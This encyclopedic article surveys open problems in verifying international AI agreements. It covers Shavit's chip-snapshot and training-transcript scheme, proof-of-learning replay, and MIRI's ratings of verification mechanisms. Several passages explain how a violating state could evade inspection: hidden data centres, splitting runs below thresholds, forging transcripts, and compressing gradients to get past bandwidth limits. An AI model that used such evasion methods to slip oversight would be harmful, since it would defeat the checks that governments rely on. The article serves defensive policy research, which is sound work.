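# Open problems in verifying international agreements on AI development

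## What verifying an AI agreement involves

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. For artificial intelligence (AI), it would mean that a government or international body could check whether another government and the companies on its territory keep to agreed limits on powerful AI systems. Such limits might concern a system's size, the tests it has to pass before release, or its military use. Much of the equipment needed to check them does not exist yet or exists only as a prototype. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore published lists of open problems, describing what engineers and governments would have to invent, build or test before anyone could rely on verification.

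No international agreement on AI with verification of this kind was in force in late November 2026. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which legal scholars regard as the first binding AI treaty, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a news analysis by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that only the European Union had deposited one as of September 2026. In November the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in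 charge of military AI*.

### Why rivals would want to check each other

Restraint in AI development is worthwhile for a state only if the other side shows it too, so each side needs to be able to check whether the other does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers were careless. A state that takes care on its own weakens its AI industry and still faces the danger from careless developers abroad.

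Concern about falling behind rivals already affects domestic AI regulation. Baker and colleagues cite lobbyists in the United States Congress who argued that strict safety rules would let China take the lead, and they describe the Chinese government as backing away from its own stricter proposals for a similar reason. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, expects that governments in general might refuse to regulate their own companies until they can see rivals doing the same.

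The argument applies most strongly to rules that require giving up a military or commercial advantage, and for those rules the comparison with nuclear weapons is apt. It applies less to safety testing, because a government that fears an accident in its own laboratories has some reason to test its models whatever others do. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) places AI among the harder things to verify, because information about a rival state's conduct may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured.

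Detecting a violation is also separate from punishing it. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conducts inspections and refers apparent violations to states for action, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. Inspectors do not always need to catch the forbidden act itself. If a party refuses to cooperate, the others can presume it has something to hide, and a treaty can define the refusal itself as a violation.

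### Why large-scale AI leaves something to check

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the everyday use of a finished model, in which the weights stay fixed while chips compute an answer to each request. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

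Both activities come down to arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 specialised AI chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run comes to

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single chip of that kind would need more than 1,200 years for the same work. Training a model of this size quickly takes a great many chips, along with electricity, cooling and one or more buildings to house them. Baker and colleagues describe such projects as industrial undertakings on the scale of billions of dollars. They limit their analysis to what they call large-scale use, meaning the computation that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They add that a treaty could set a far higher threshold, since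 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

Chips are also a better target for inspection than the other ingredients of AI. Electricity has countless other uses, so an inspector who tried to account for all of it would intrude on most of the economy. Data and algorithms fit on a storage device that a person can carry.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leaves gaps. Rules on large-scale computing do not cover someone who runs a few copies of a powerful model on a modest number of chips, and a model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. Chips improve and training methods become more efficient, so any fixed amount of computation gets cheaper and easier to hide each year. They conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach permanently. Verification could be used to monitor the newest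 systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

Even after finding the building, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about the computation inside it without special tools, as the Oxford group points out. Testing the AI products that a company sells would not be enough either. A violator might never release the forbidden system to the public, or might recognise the inspector's questions and answer them with a different model. Some rules also concern a model's history, such as the data its developer used, and questioning the finished product is not a reliable way to check that.

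### Four things to establish

Researchers call the party being checked for compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms that come from computer security. In an international agreement, the Prover would normally be a government, which is responsible for the companies on its territory. The Verifier could be an international agency like the IAEA or the other government in the agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

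In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the Prover first declares in confidence which large collections of AI chips its organisations own and what they have used the chips for. The second declaration would include model weights, training code, training data and records of use. The Verifier then has to find out whether the declarations are true and complete. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and divided this work into four tasks. To illustrate all four, suppose two states agree that anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must declare the run and, before deploying the model widely, test how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

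**Declared models and outputs came about as claimed.** A laboratory declares a training run and submits the code, the data and the resulting weights. It might have submitted a weaker model than the one it means to use, or left weapons-related documents out of the data it reports. The Verifier needs evidence that the submitted code and data produced the submitted weights. After release, it also needs evidence that the laboratory's answers to users come from the model that passed the test. Work declared as unrelated to AI needs checking too, because a declared climate simulation might be a training run.

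**The Verifier must check that declared models, data and code have the required properties**, because an honest declaration can still reveal a breach. For example, the laboratory might report a deployment and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. To check a model, the Verifier runs the agreed weapons test on it, or confirms that someone has run it, and compares the result with the agreed limit. How well such tests measure danger is a separate, unsolved question. Even a perfect test would be useless if the Verifier could not run it without exposing secrets.

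**The declared work accounts for all use of the known data centres.** Suppose the laboratory's data centre holds 20,000 chips, and its declared jobs account for the work of 15,000 of them over three months. The other 5,000 chips could have done the 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run described above, and nobody would have tested the resulting model. The Verifier therefore has to estimate how much computing the site could have done and compare it with the total of the declared jobs. Specialists call this compute accounting.

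The Verifier must establish that **no hidden data centres exist**. The laboratory, or a military agency that has declared nothing, might train the model on chips unknown to the Verifier. These chips could be in a secret facility, in an undeclared hall of a known one, or spread across many small sites controlled by one organisation. Baker and colleagues count such sites as a single cluster if their combined computing power is large enough.

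If all four statements are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because every large-scale use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared and the tasks cover both. Most of this work is the same whichever rule the agreement sets. For example, the Verifier must identify which models, data and code the Prover used whether the agreement halts further development, requires the sharing of access to a model, or limits military models.

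But a violator needs to defeat only one of the four, so the whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false training record, a failed test or an unexplained job 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, a sensible violator would build the hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Spending more on training records would then do very little to improve detection. Baker and colleagues call this weakest-part rule an approximation, partly because hiding places differ in cost.

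It also leaves out violations that a Prover spreads over several places. For example, a Prover could do 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training in a known data centre and another 0.6 × 10²⁵ in a hidden one. Each part is below the limit of 10²⁵, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier look for anything above half the limit in each place, so that two undetected parts cannot add up to a violation. This requires instruments that are twice as sensitive. With methods that rely on random samples and estimates, a small violation may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

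### Catching cheats and keeping secrets

No government or company would let a Verifier read everything in its data centres, even though such a Verifier would be hard to deceive. The most important declarations contain model weights and training methods, and a rival who obtained them would gain much of what the developer had paid for. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that states could also disclose the location of data centres.

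The Verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack adds that a Prover who knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose.

Any design has to trade these demands against each other. If the Verifier may only run a fixed test and receive a pass or a fail, very little can leak, but an inspector who notices something odd cannot follow it up. Letting people question the system further would help catch a clever cheat, but it would also give them more opportunity to carry secrets away. Confidential Computing, which some recent AI chips offer, can partly ease this conflict. It keeps data encrypted during use and can attest to which program is running, so two parties can agree on a test and see only its result. Harack considers this probably good enough for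 commercial models, but he would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China, the two states whose agreement would matter most.

### How the lists of open problems arose

The field is usually traced to April 2020, when 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their promises. Outsiders could not check developers' ethical principles, so the report called for "verifiable claims", defined as falsifiable statements whose likely truth can be assessed with evidence and arguments. Its ten recommendations, many of which came out of an April 2019 workshop, ranged from outside audits and rewards for finding flaws to better tools for interpreting models. Two recommendations on hardware, which later lists took up, were that industry and academia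 develop security features for AI chips and that at least one laboratory measure in great detail how much computing power a single project used. The report was mainly about how much users, regulators and the public could trust companies, and it discussed arms control only in an appendix. But it also raised the question of how a developer could know that its competitors were following good practice instead of cutting corners, a problem that governments also face with one another.

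Work on international agreements followed once governments began to pay close attention to large AI models in 2023. That year Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training of large models through the chips used to train them. The RAND paper appeared in July 2025, the same month as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and about twenty other institutions. That November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other. By 2026 pilot systems were under construction on racks of AI chips, as Amodo described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building some of this hardware itself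 and has an interest in the field's growth. On 24 November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was among the 59 authors in 2020. They judged that some of the available mechanisms were more mature than others and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries would take further research and testing.

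## Shavit's 2023 scheme for proving what a training run did

Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March 2023, while at Harvard University. The paper deals mainly with the first of the four tasks above, showing that a model was produced as its developer claims. Its design has gaps, which Shavit hoped other researchers would fill. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

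Shavit's scheme relies on the fact that a chip training a model must hold some of the model's weights in memory. The values of those weights depend on the run's starting weights, its settings, and the data used so far and their order, so a copy of them works as a fingerprint of the run. If chips save such copies at times their owner cannot predict, the owner will later have to account for each one.

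### From the chip to the inspector

Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly halts work at random moments and saves a copy of the shard, called a weight snapshot, to storage that the owner controls. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. It stores the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.

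The owner keeps a training transcript of every run. It contains the settings and random seeds, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The owner must match every hash that a chip has logged to the transcript of the run that produced it. Small runs need transcripts too, because a Verifier who sees a single shard cannot tell whether it belonged to a small model or a very large one.

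Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register that lists the owner of every AI chip. They visit the data centre, or the owner sends the chips to a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumed that a state with unlimited access to a chip could eventually defeat its defences, but most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide from an inspector. The register would start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

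The Verifier never reads the transcripts. The owner first gives the Verifier only their hashes. Later the owner loads the real weights and data into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have approved and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, repeats parts of the training, tests whether the run obeyed the agreed rule, and reports a pass or a fail.

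### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so inspectors can work with a sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of an owner's chips did undeclared training and that inspectors check 300 chips at random. Each check has a 0.99 chance of landing on an innocent chip. The probability of finding at least one chip that took part is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

For a large fleet, this result depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total number. If only 0.1 per cent took part, 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 checks.

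The calculation assumes that the register is complete, that the owner cannot predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that every chip used in the forbidden run holds a snapshot from it. It also assumes that the inspectors always recognise such a snapshot as evidence, which means they never accept a false transcript.

Shavit's own formula drops the assumption about snapshots. To detect a run with probability p, the Verifier has to inspect s chips in each monitoring period, where

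s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))).

Here *Tₘ* is the length of the monitoring period in days, *T* the length of the run in days, and *H* its size in FLOP. The owner has *C* chips, each with a capacity of *a* FLOP per day and taking *f* snapshots per day on average. *H/aTC* is the share of the chips that the run needs, which was 1 per cent in the example. The last bracket is the probability that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, this probability is 0.95, and the chance of detection in the example falls only from 95.1 to 94.3 per cent. With one snapshot every hundred days, it would be 0.26, and the same 300 checks would have only a 54 per cent chance of detection.

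Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check per year to detect a run with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end. He assumed one snapshot every ten days and chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second:

| Size of the run | Checks per year, owner with 100,000 chips | Checks per year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
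| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Bigger training runs need more chips, so they are easier to find. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

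Under the formula, only snapshots taken after a run crosses the limit are evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped before then. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the size H, and a Verifier who wants to catch smaller excesses has to enter a lower value for H and check more chips. An owner who uses fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because the chips go through more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

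More checks cannot make up for a weak test of transcripts, because the test's misses would probably not be independent. A forgery good enough to explain one snapshot is likely to explain the others from the same run, and then 3,000 checks would do no better than 300. If the misses were independent, 300 checks would find the run in the example 78 per cent of the time, even with a test that missed half of all false transcripts.

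### Replaying a segment of training

Shavit based the transcript test on an idea from a different field. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they had trained it, and a way to catch faulty work when many computers train a model together. The proof is a record that lets another party retrace training from the starting weights to the finished model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data each step used, along with hashes of those data and the settings.

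To check the record, the Verifier loads one saved set of weights, Wₜ, and repeats the next k steps with the recorded data. This gives a new set of weights, W′ₜ₊ₖ, to compare with the recorded set, Wₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. To save computing, Jia and colleagues had the Verifier replay only the segments in which the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, and they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see in large jumps. The Verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.

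The test needs a tolerance because two honest runs of the same program can end with different weights. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1, but adding −65,504 and 1 first gives a total of 0, because that first sum is rounded to −65,504. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of chip combine the parts in different orders. The paper also reports a short multiplication that gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Each training step starts from the results of the last, so such differences can grow.

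The test needs a tolerance above zero for honest developers to pass, but any false record within that tolerance also passes. Jia and colleagues suggested setting the tolerance, δ, to the average size of a few weight updates, which lets a cheat's record be off by about one update in every replayed segment. The right value also changes with the chip, the model, the data and the number of steps between saved weights, so two governments would have to agree on it repeatedly. A Prover who narrowly failed could also blame the hardware.

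Later researchers showed that cheaters could forge early proofs of this kind. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this weakness to these numerical differences.

An arms-control Verifier faces a tougher opponent than the forger Jia and colleagues considered, who had not trained the model and did not know the random choices made in training. They counted a forgery as a success only if it took less computation than honest training. A state that has broken an agreement did train the model, knows every detail of the run, and may be willing to use as much computation again to hide it. A proof must hold up even against this opponent, a stricter requirement that Shavit called "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". He did not claim to have a method that met it, but he suggested some ways to make forgery harder. The developer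 could log a hash of the data and settings on the chips before training starts, when nobody can know what the later snapshots will contain. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat would have to commit to a false transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

### Proving which data went in

Four months later, Shavit and two colleagues from Toronto narrowed the question to the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a Verifier confirm which data produced a given set of weights. An honest account should pass with high probability, and a false one should fail even if the Prover has plenty of computing power to prepare it.

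One safeguard prevents the Prover from choosing the starting weights. The Prover hashes every item in the data set and combines the hashes into a random seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order. A developer who has trained on forbidden data therefore cannot easily find an innocent data set that leads to the same final weights.

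Choi and colleagues also found a way to test the record without repeating the training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. They measured it as the model's average error on examples held back from training minus its error on the example being tested. When they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, the effect for each batch of data was strongest in the weights saved immediately after that batch. This peak is missing if a developer invents a set of weights or claims data that the model never saw. The effect was clearer in larger models, with up to a billion parameters, though it seemed weaker near the end of training. Testing 1 per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training.

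When Choi and colleagues left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data in a segment, the memorisation test distinguished even the 5 per cent omission from honest training. The test did not detect undeclared data, because the Verifier cannot test for documents it has never seen. When they added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent computer code, to a single segment, the test showed nothing, but the weights moved further than usual in that segment. This would prompt the Verifier to replay the segment, and the replay showed the discrepancy. They acknowledged that a modest addition in a few segments could escape both checks.

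This weakness is a problem for an agreement on dangerous capabilities, because a laboratory that trains a model on weapons research would want to hide that data, and the relevant documents may be a small share of the total. Choi and colleagues described their tests as an opening proposal without proven guarantees. They also assumed that the Prover trusts the Verifier with the data and weights, and left the protection of secrets to later work.

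### What Shavit left open

Shavit wrote that "there may be a long way to go" before training transcripts are both efficient to check and hard to forge. He asked for methods with proven security, since the existing ones relied on rules of thumb. He did not rate the open problems by difficulty.

Shavit also saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor. This leaves a large gap, because exempt chips can train models as well as monitored ones can. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The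 data came from cooperative settings, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them.

Shavit considered it easier to locate the weights in a chip's memory, and sketched a solution in which the chip also logs the program it is running. He was more worried about the trusted cluster, which needs hardware similar to the Prover's. That hardware may be expensive or secret, so he asked for tests that do not repeat the training. He also wanted a low overhead, because he expected developers to accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent. He called making large runs repeatable "itself a nontrivial technical challenge". He left sabotage of chips during manufacture outside the scope of his paper, though a Verifier cannot trust the snapshots without some defence against it. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many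 without the security features that the logging requires, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. He wrote that if these problems proved unsolvable, the design would have to change or offer weaker guarantees.

### Removing the tolerance

Much of the progress since then has been in making replays exact. If honest training always gave identical weights, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero and investigate any difference.

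Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on a small scale in 2024. In their method, the trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result after each stage, which usually removes the differences between chips. Occasionally two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the auditor rounds the same way. They got identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, both in training a 23-million-parameter image model and in further training of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

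Exact results also reduce the computing needed to settle disputes. Both sides can arrange the hashes of their saved weights in a tree and search it by repeated halving for the first point of disagreement. In a run with a million saved sets of weights, about 20 comparisons would find it, and a judge would then need to repeat only the short stretch of training before that point. *Verde* (2025) continues the search down to a single mathematical operation within one step. It uses a software library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every type of chip. Fixing the order increased computing by about 60 per cent for a language model with a billion parameters, far above the 20 per cent that Shavit considered hard to accept.

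Badash and colleagues' method does not slow down the developer. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round numbers, and wrote a program that reproduces the chips' results on an ordinary processor. In their tests it matched the chips exactly, even for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The Verifier has to know which type of chip did the original work but does not need to own one, which could ease Shavit's problem with the trusted cluster. So far the method covers only matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI. Replaying a whole training run would also require matching the other operations and the way thousands of chips combine their results.

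Srivastava and colleagues had left training across many machines for future work. In September 2026 Gensyn, the company that develops RepOps, released a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that addresses this problem. According to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), the developers fixed the order of additions inside each chip and between machines, and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. They published the data, the code and the weights from every hundredth step. They report that anyone can repeat any step of the main training phase on a single NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Nobody could repeat the whole run on such a machine, so they propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

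That is a considerable advance on the models of 2024, although the evidence comes from the company and the model is small by current standards. Donaghy and colleagues were also able to publish everything, which a leading laboratory would refuse to do. Under a treaty, the replays would have to happen somewhere both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still lists partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre as an important mechanism. Cryptographic proofs could in principle make replays unnecessary, but Ansari ranks proofs of training among the least mature options.

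Exact replay also checks only the segments that the Verifier repeats. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the Verifier repeats 30 of them at random. If the developer used undeclared data in a tenth of the segments, the Verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 3 per cent if all the undeclared data went into a single segment. Replaying every segment would avoid this problem, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did so for every developer would need as much computing as all of them combined.

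### Training by reinforcement learning

The methods so far work best when the training data exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The data are therefore created during the run and depend on the model's current weights. Shavit recognized that a developer could not commit to such data in advance, and he did not know how to extend the idea to this case. Choi and colleagues could adapt their seed to data that arrive in large batches, but stated that their procedure does not apply to reinforcement learning.

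Snapshots and random inspections still work, because the chips still hold weights. A developer could add every attempt and its score to the transcript, and the Verifier could replay the weight updates that followed. But it is hard to show where the attempts came from. A dishonest developer might have written some of them, or selected them by a method it did not declare. To rule this out, the Verifier would also have to recompute the model's outputs, and the same model can give different answers on different chips even with the same random seed. Once one word differs, the rest of the text may differ too, so a tolerance for small differences in weights does not help.

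Exact arithmetic might help more here than in ordinary training. If a developer commits in advance to the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seed, those choices determine every attempt, so the Verifier can reproduce each one. This would be harder if the model used websites or other outside services during training, because the developer would have to record every response. Srivastava, Choi, Donaghy and their colleagues tested their methods on fixed data sets, so their results do not show whether the methods would work here.

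The scheme as published therefore fits training on a fixed data set much better than training dominated by reinforcement learning. That limits the rules it could support, since Shavit hoped inspectors could check, among other things, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning.

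## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agendas: verifying a threshold or a halt

Shavit worked out one method in detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed the whole range of methods a Verifier could use, from spies and cameras to cryptography. They published it in November 2024 and posted it as a preprint in June 2025. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. A year after the survey, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would stop frontier development.

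Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator would be a leading state, willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They therefore wanted mechanisms that raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, such as by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Such a state could easily afford a disguise that slows training by 20 per cent.

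### Three example goals

Scher and Thiergart organised their survey around three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips do no large-scale training, and certifying tests of finished models. They chose these goals to show the variety of methods, and did not claim that the goals would make the best rules.

To locate chips, a government could combine a register like Shavit's with inspectors who count the chips in each declared data centre. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether any chips left. Alternatively, servers at known places could estimate each chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could send the same reply from somewhere else.

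Scher and Thiergart, like Shavit, would follow chips from the few factories that make them. They thought this more reliable than searching for data centres, partly because several small ones might train one model together. But millions of AI chips were already in use, and as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

Confirming that known chips do no large-scale training is harder, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. One approach is compute accounting, but the totals can be ambiguous. If a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ could be undeclared work, or it could be calculations repeated to save memory, as is common in training software. The other approach avoids this ambiguity by showing that the chips could not have taken part in a large run, whatever they were doing.

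Scher and Thiergart also proposed learning the physical signature of each permitted job. An inspector reads the code while sensors record the chips' power draw and network traffic. After that, the inspector watches only the sensors and asks to see the code again if the readings change.

Scher and Thiergart expected Confidential Computing to eventually help certify tests, but they considered the quality of the tests a long-term scientific problem. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

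### Ratings and development times

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means that they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means a very difficult technical project or one that governments are particularly unlikely to accept. These are their main estimates:

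| Purpose | Mechanism | Feasibility | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Register of owners and locations | High | under 1 |
| | Guarded perimeters and exits | High | under 2 |
| | Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 |
| | Location from timed messages | High | 2–4 |
| | Operating licences for existing chips | Medium | 1–3 |
| | Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 |
| Checking use | Unplugging a data centre | High | under 1 |
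| | Register of training transcripts | High | under 1 |
| | Signatures of permitted jobs | High | under 2 |
| | Bandwidth limits in network equipment | High | 1–2 |
| | Compute accounting | Medium | under 1 |
| | Inspectors reading code | Medium | 1–2 |
| | Proof that a training transcript is true | Medium | 1–3 |
| | Chips that can only do inference | Medium | 1–4 |
| | Recomputation of a sample of the work | Medium | 1–5 |
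| | Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 |
| | Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 |
| | Bandwidth limits built into chips | Medium | 3–5 |
| | Recognising training by the number format | Low | under 1 |
| | Blocking training operations on chips | Low | 2–15 |
| Certifying tests | Developers reporting their own results | High | under 1 |
| | Cryptographic record of a model's changes | Medium | 1–3 |
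| | Confidential Computing to identify the model | Medium | 1–4 |
| | Better science of evaluation | Medium | 1–5 |
| Several goals | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | under 1 |

Of the mechanisms for the three goals, blocking training operations is the furthest off. A chip with this feature would block backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Backpropagation closely resembles the mathematics of permitted work, so governments would probably have to replace the standard AI software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them. Scher and Thiergart thought this might be impossible. They gave a range of "1–100?" years for a mechanism outside the three goals, training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an agreement.

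A mechanism can be rated highly and still provide weak evidence. Developers could report their own test results immediately, but such reports would give a rival very little confidence. Development times depend heavily on whether a mechanism needs new hardware. Limiting bandwidth with network equipment would take one or two years, while building the same limit into chips would take three to five, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and data centres would have to install them.

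Scher and Thiergart called their assumptions very optimistic. They assumed political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and described most of the ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates. MIRI left the main conclusions unchanged in 2026, but noted a growing market for chips specialised for inference, such as those from Groq. These chips would probably train models inefficiently, if at all. A determined state might still use them for training, so a treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be unable to train models.

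### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Scher and Thiergart regarded limiting it as one of the most promising near-term ways to rule out large training runs, because this requires neither new AI chips nor access to anyone's code. A data centre would group its chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections within each pod and very slow connections to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them.

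The idea relies on a difference between inference and the usual way of training large models. In inference, a pod can hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests on its own, so only the text of the requests and answers has to pass in and out. In large training runs, many groups of chips work on different batches of data at the same time. They have to combine their results before the next step, and each group's results include a number, called a gradient, for every weight in the model.

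If the model has 100 billion weights and each gradient takes up two bytes, a full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. A pod that produces 100,000 words or word fragments per second, at four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes per second. A 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry three times that much text, but would need about 44 hours to send the gradients once. A training run with 10,000 steps would need about 51 years for these transfers alone.

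A cheater could try to send less data between pods. If the pods combined their results only once every 500 steps and compressed the data to a quarter of its size, the transfers in the example would take nine days in total. Experiments would be needed to determine whether such training would produce an equally good model. Progress in distributed training would make this more likely, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledged that such progress could make the limits ineffective. The Verifier could respond by reducing the bandwidth further, but that would restrict permitted uses. Even the original limits might allow only text, since images and video require much more data.

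Bandwidth limits also do not prevent training inside a pod. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, 128 chips would need 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 226 days for 10²⁴ FLOP. Pods of this size therefore suit a rule against the largest runs, but would be too big for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### When inspectors can replace technology

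Scher and Thiergart were hopeful about verification because they thought physical access could often substitute for the technology that was still immature. The abstract of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on MIRI's website adds the condition that the governments involved have enough political will.

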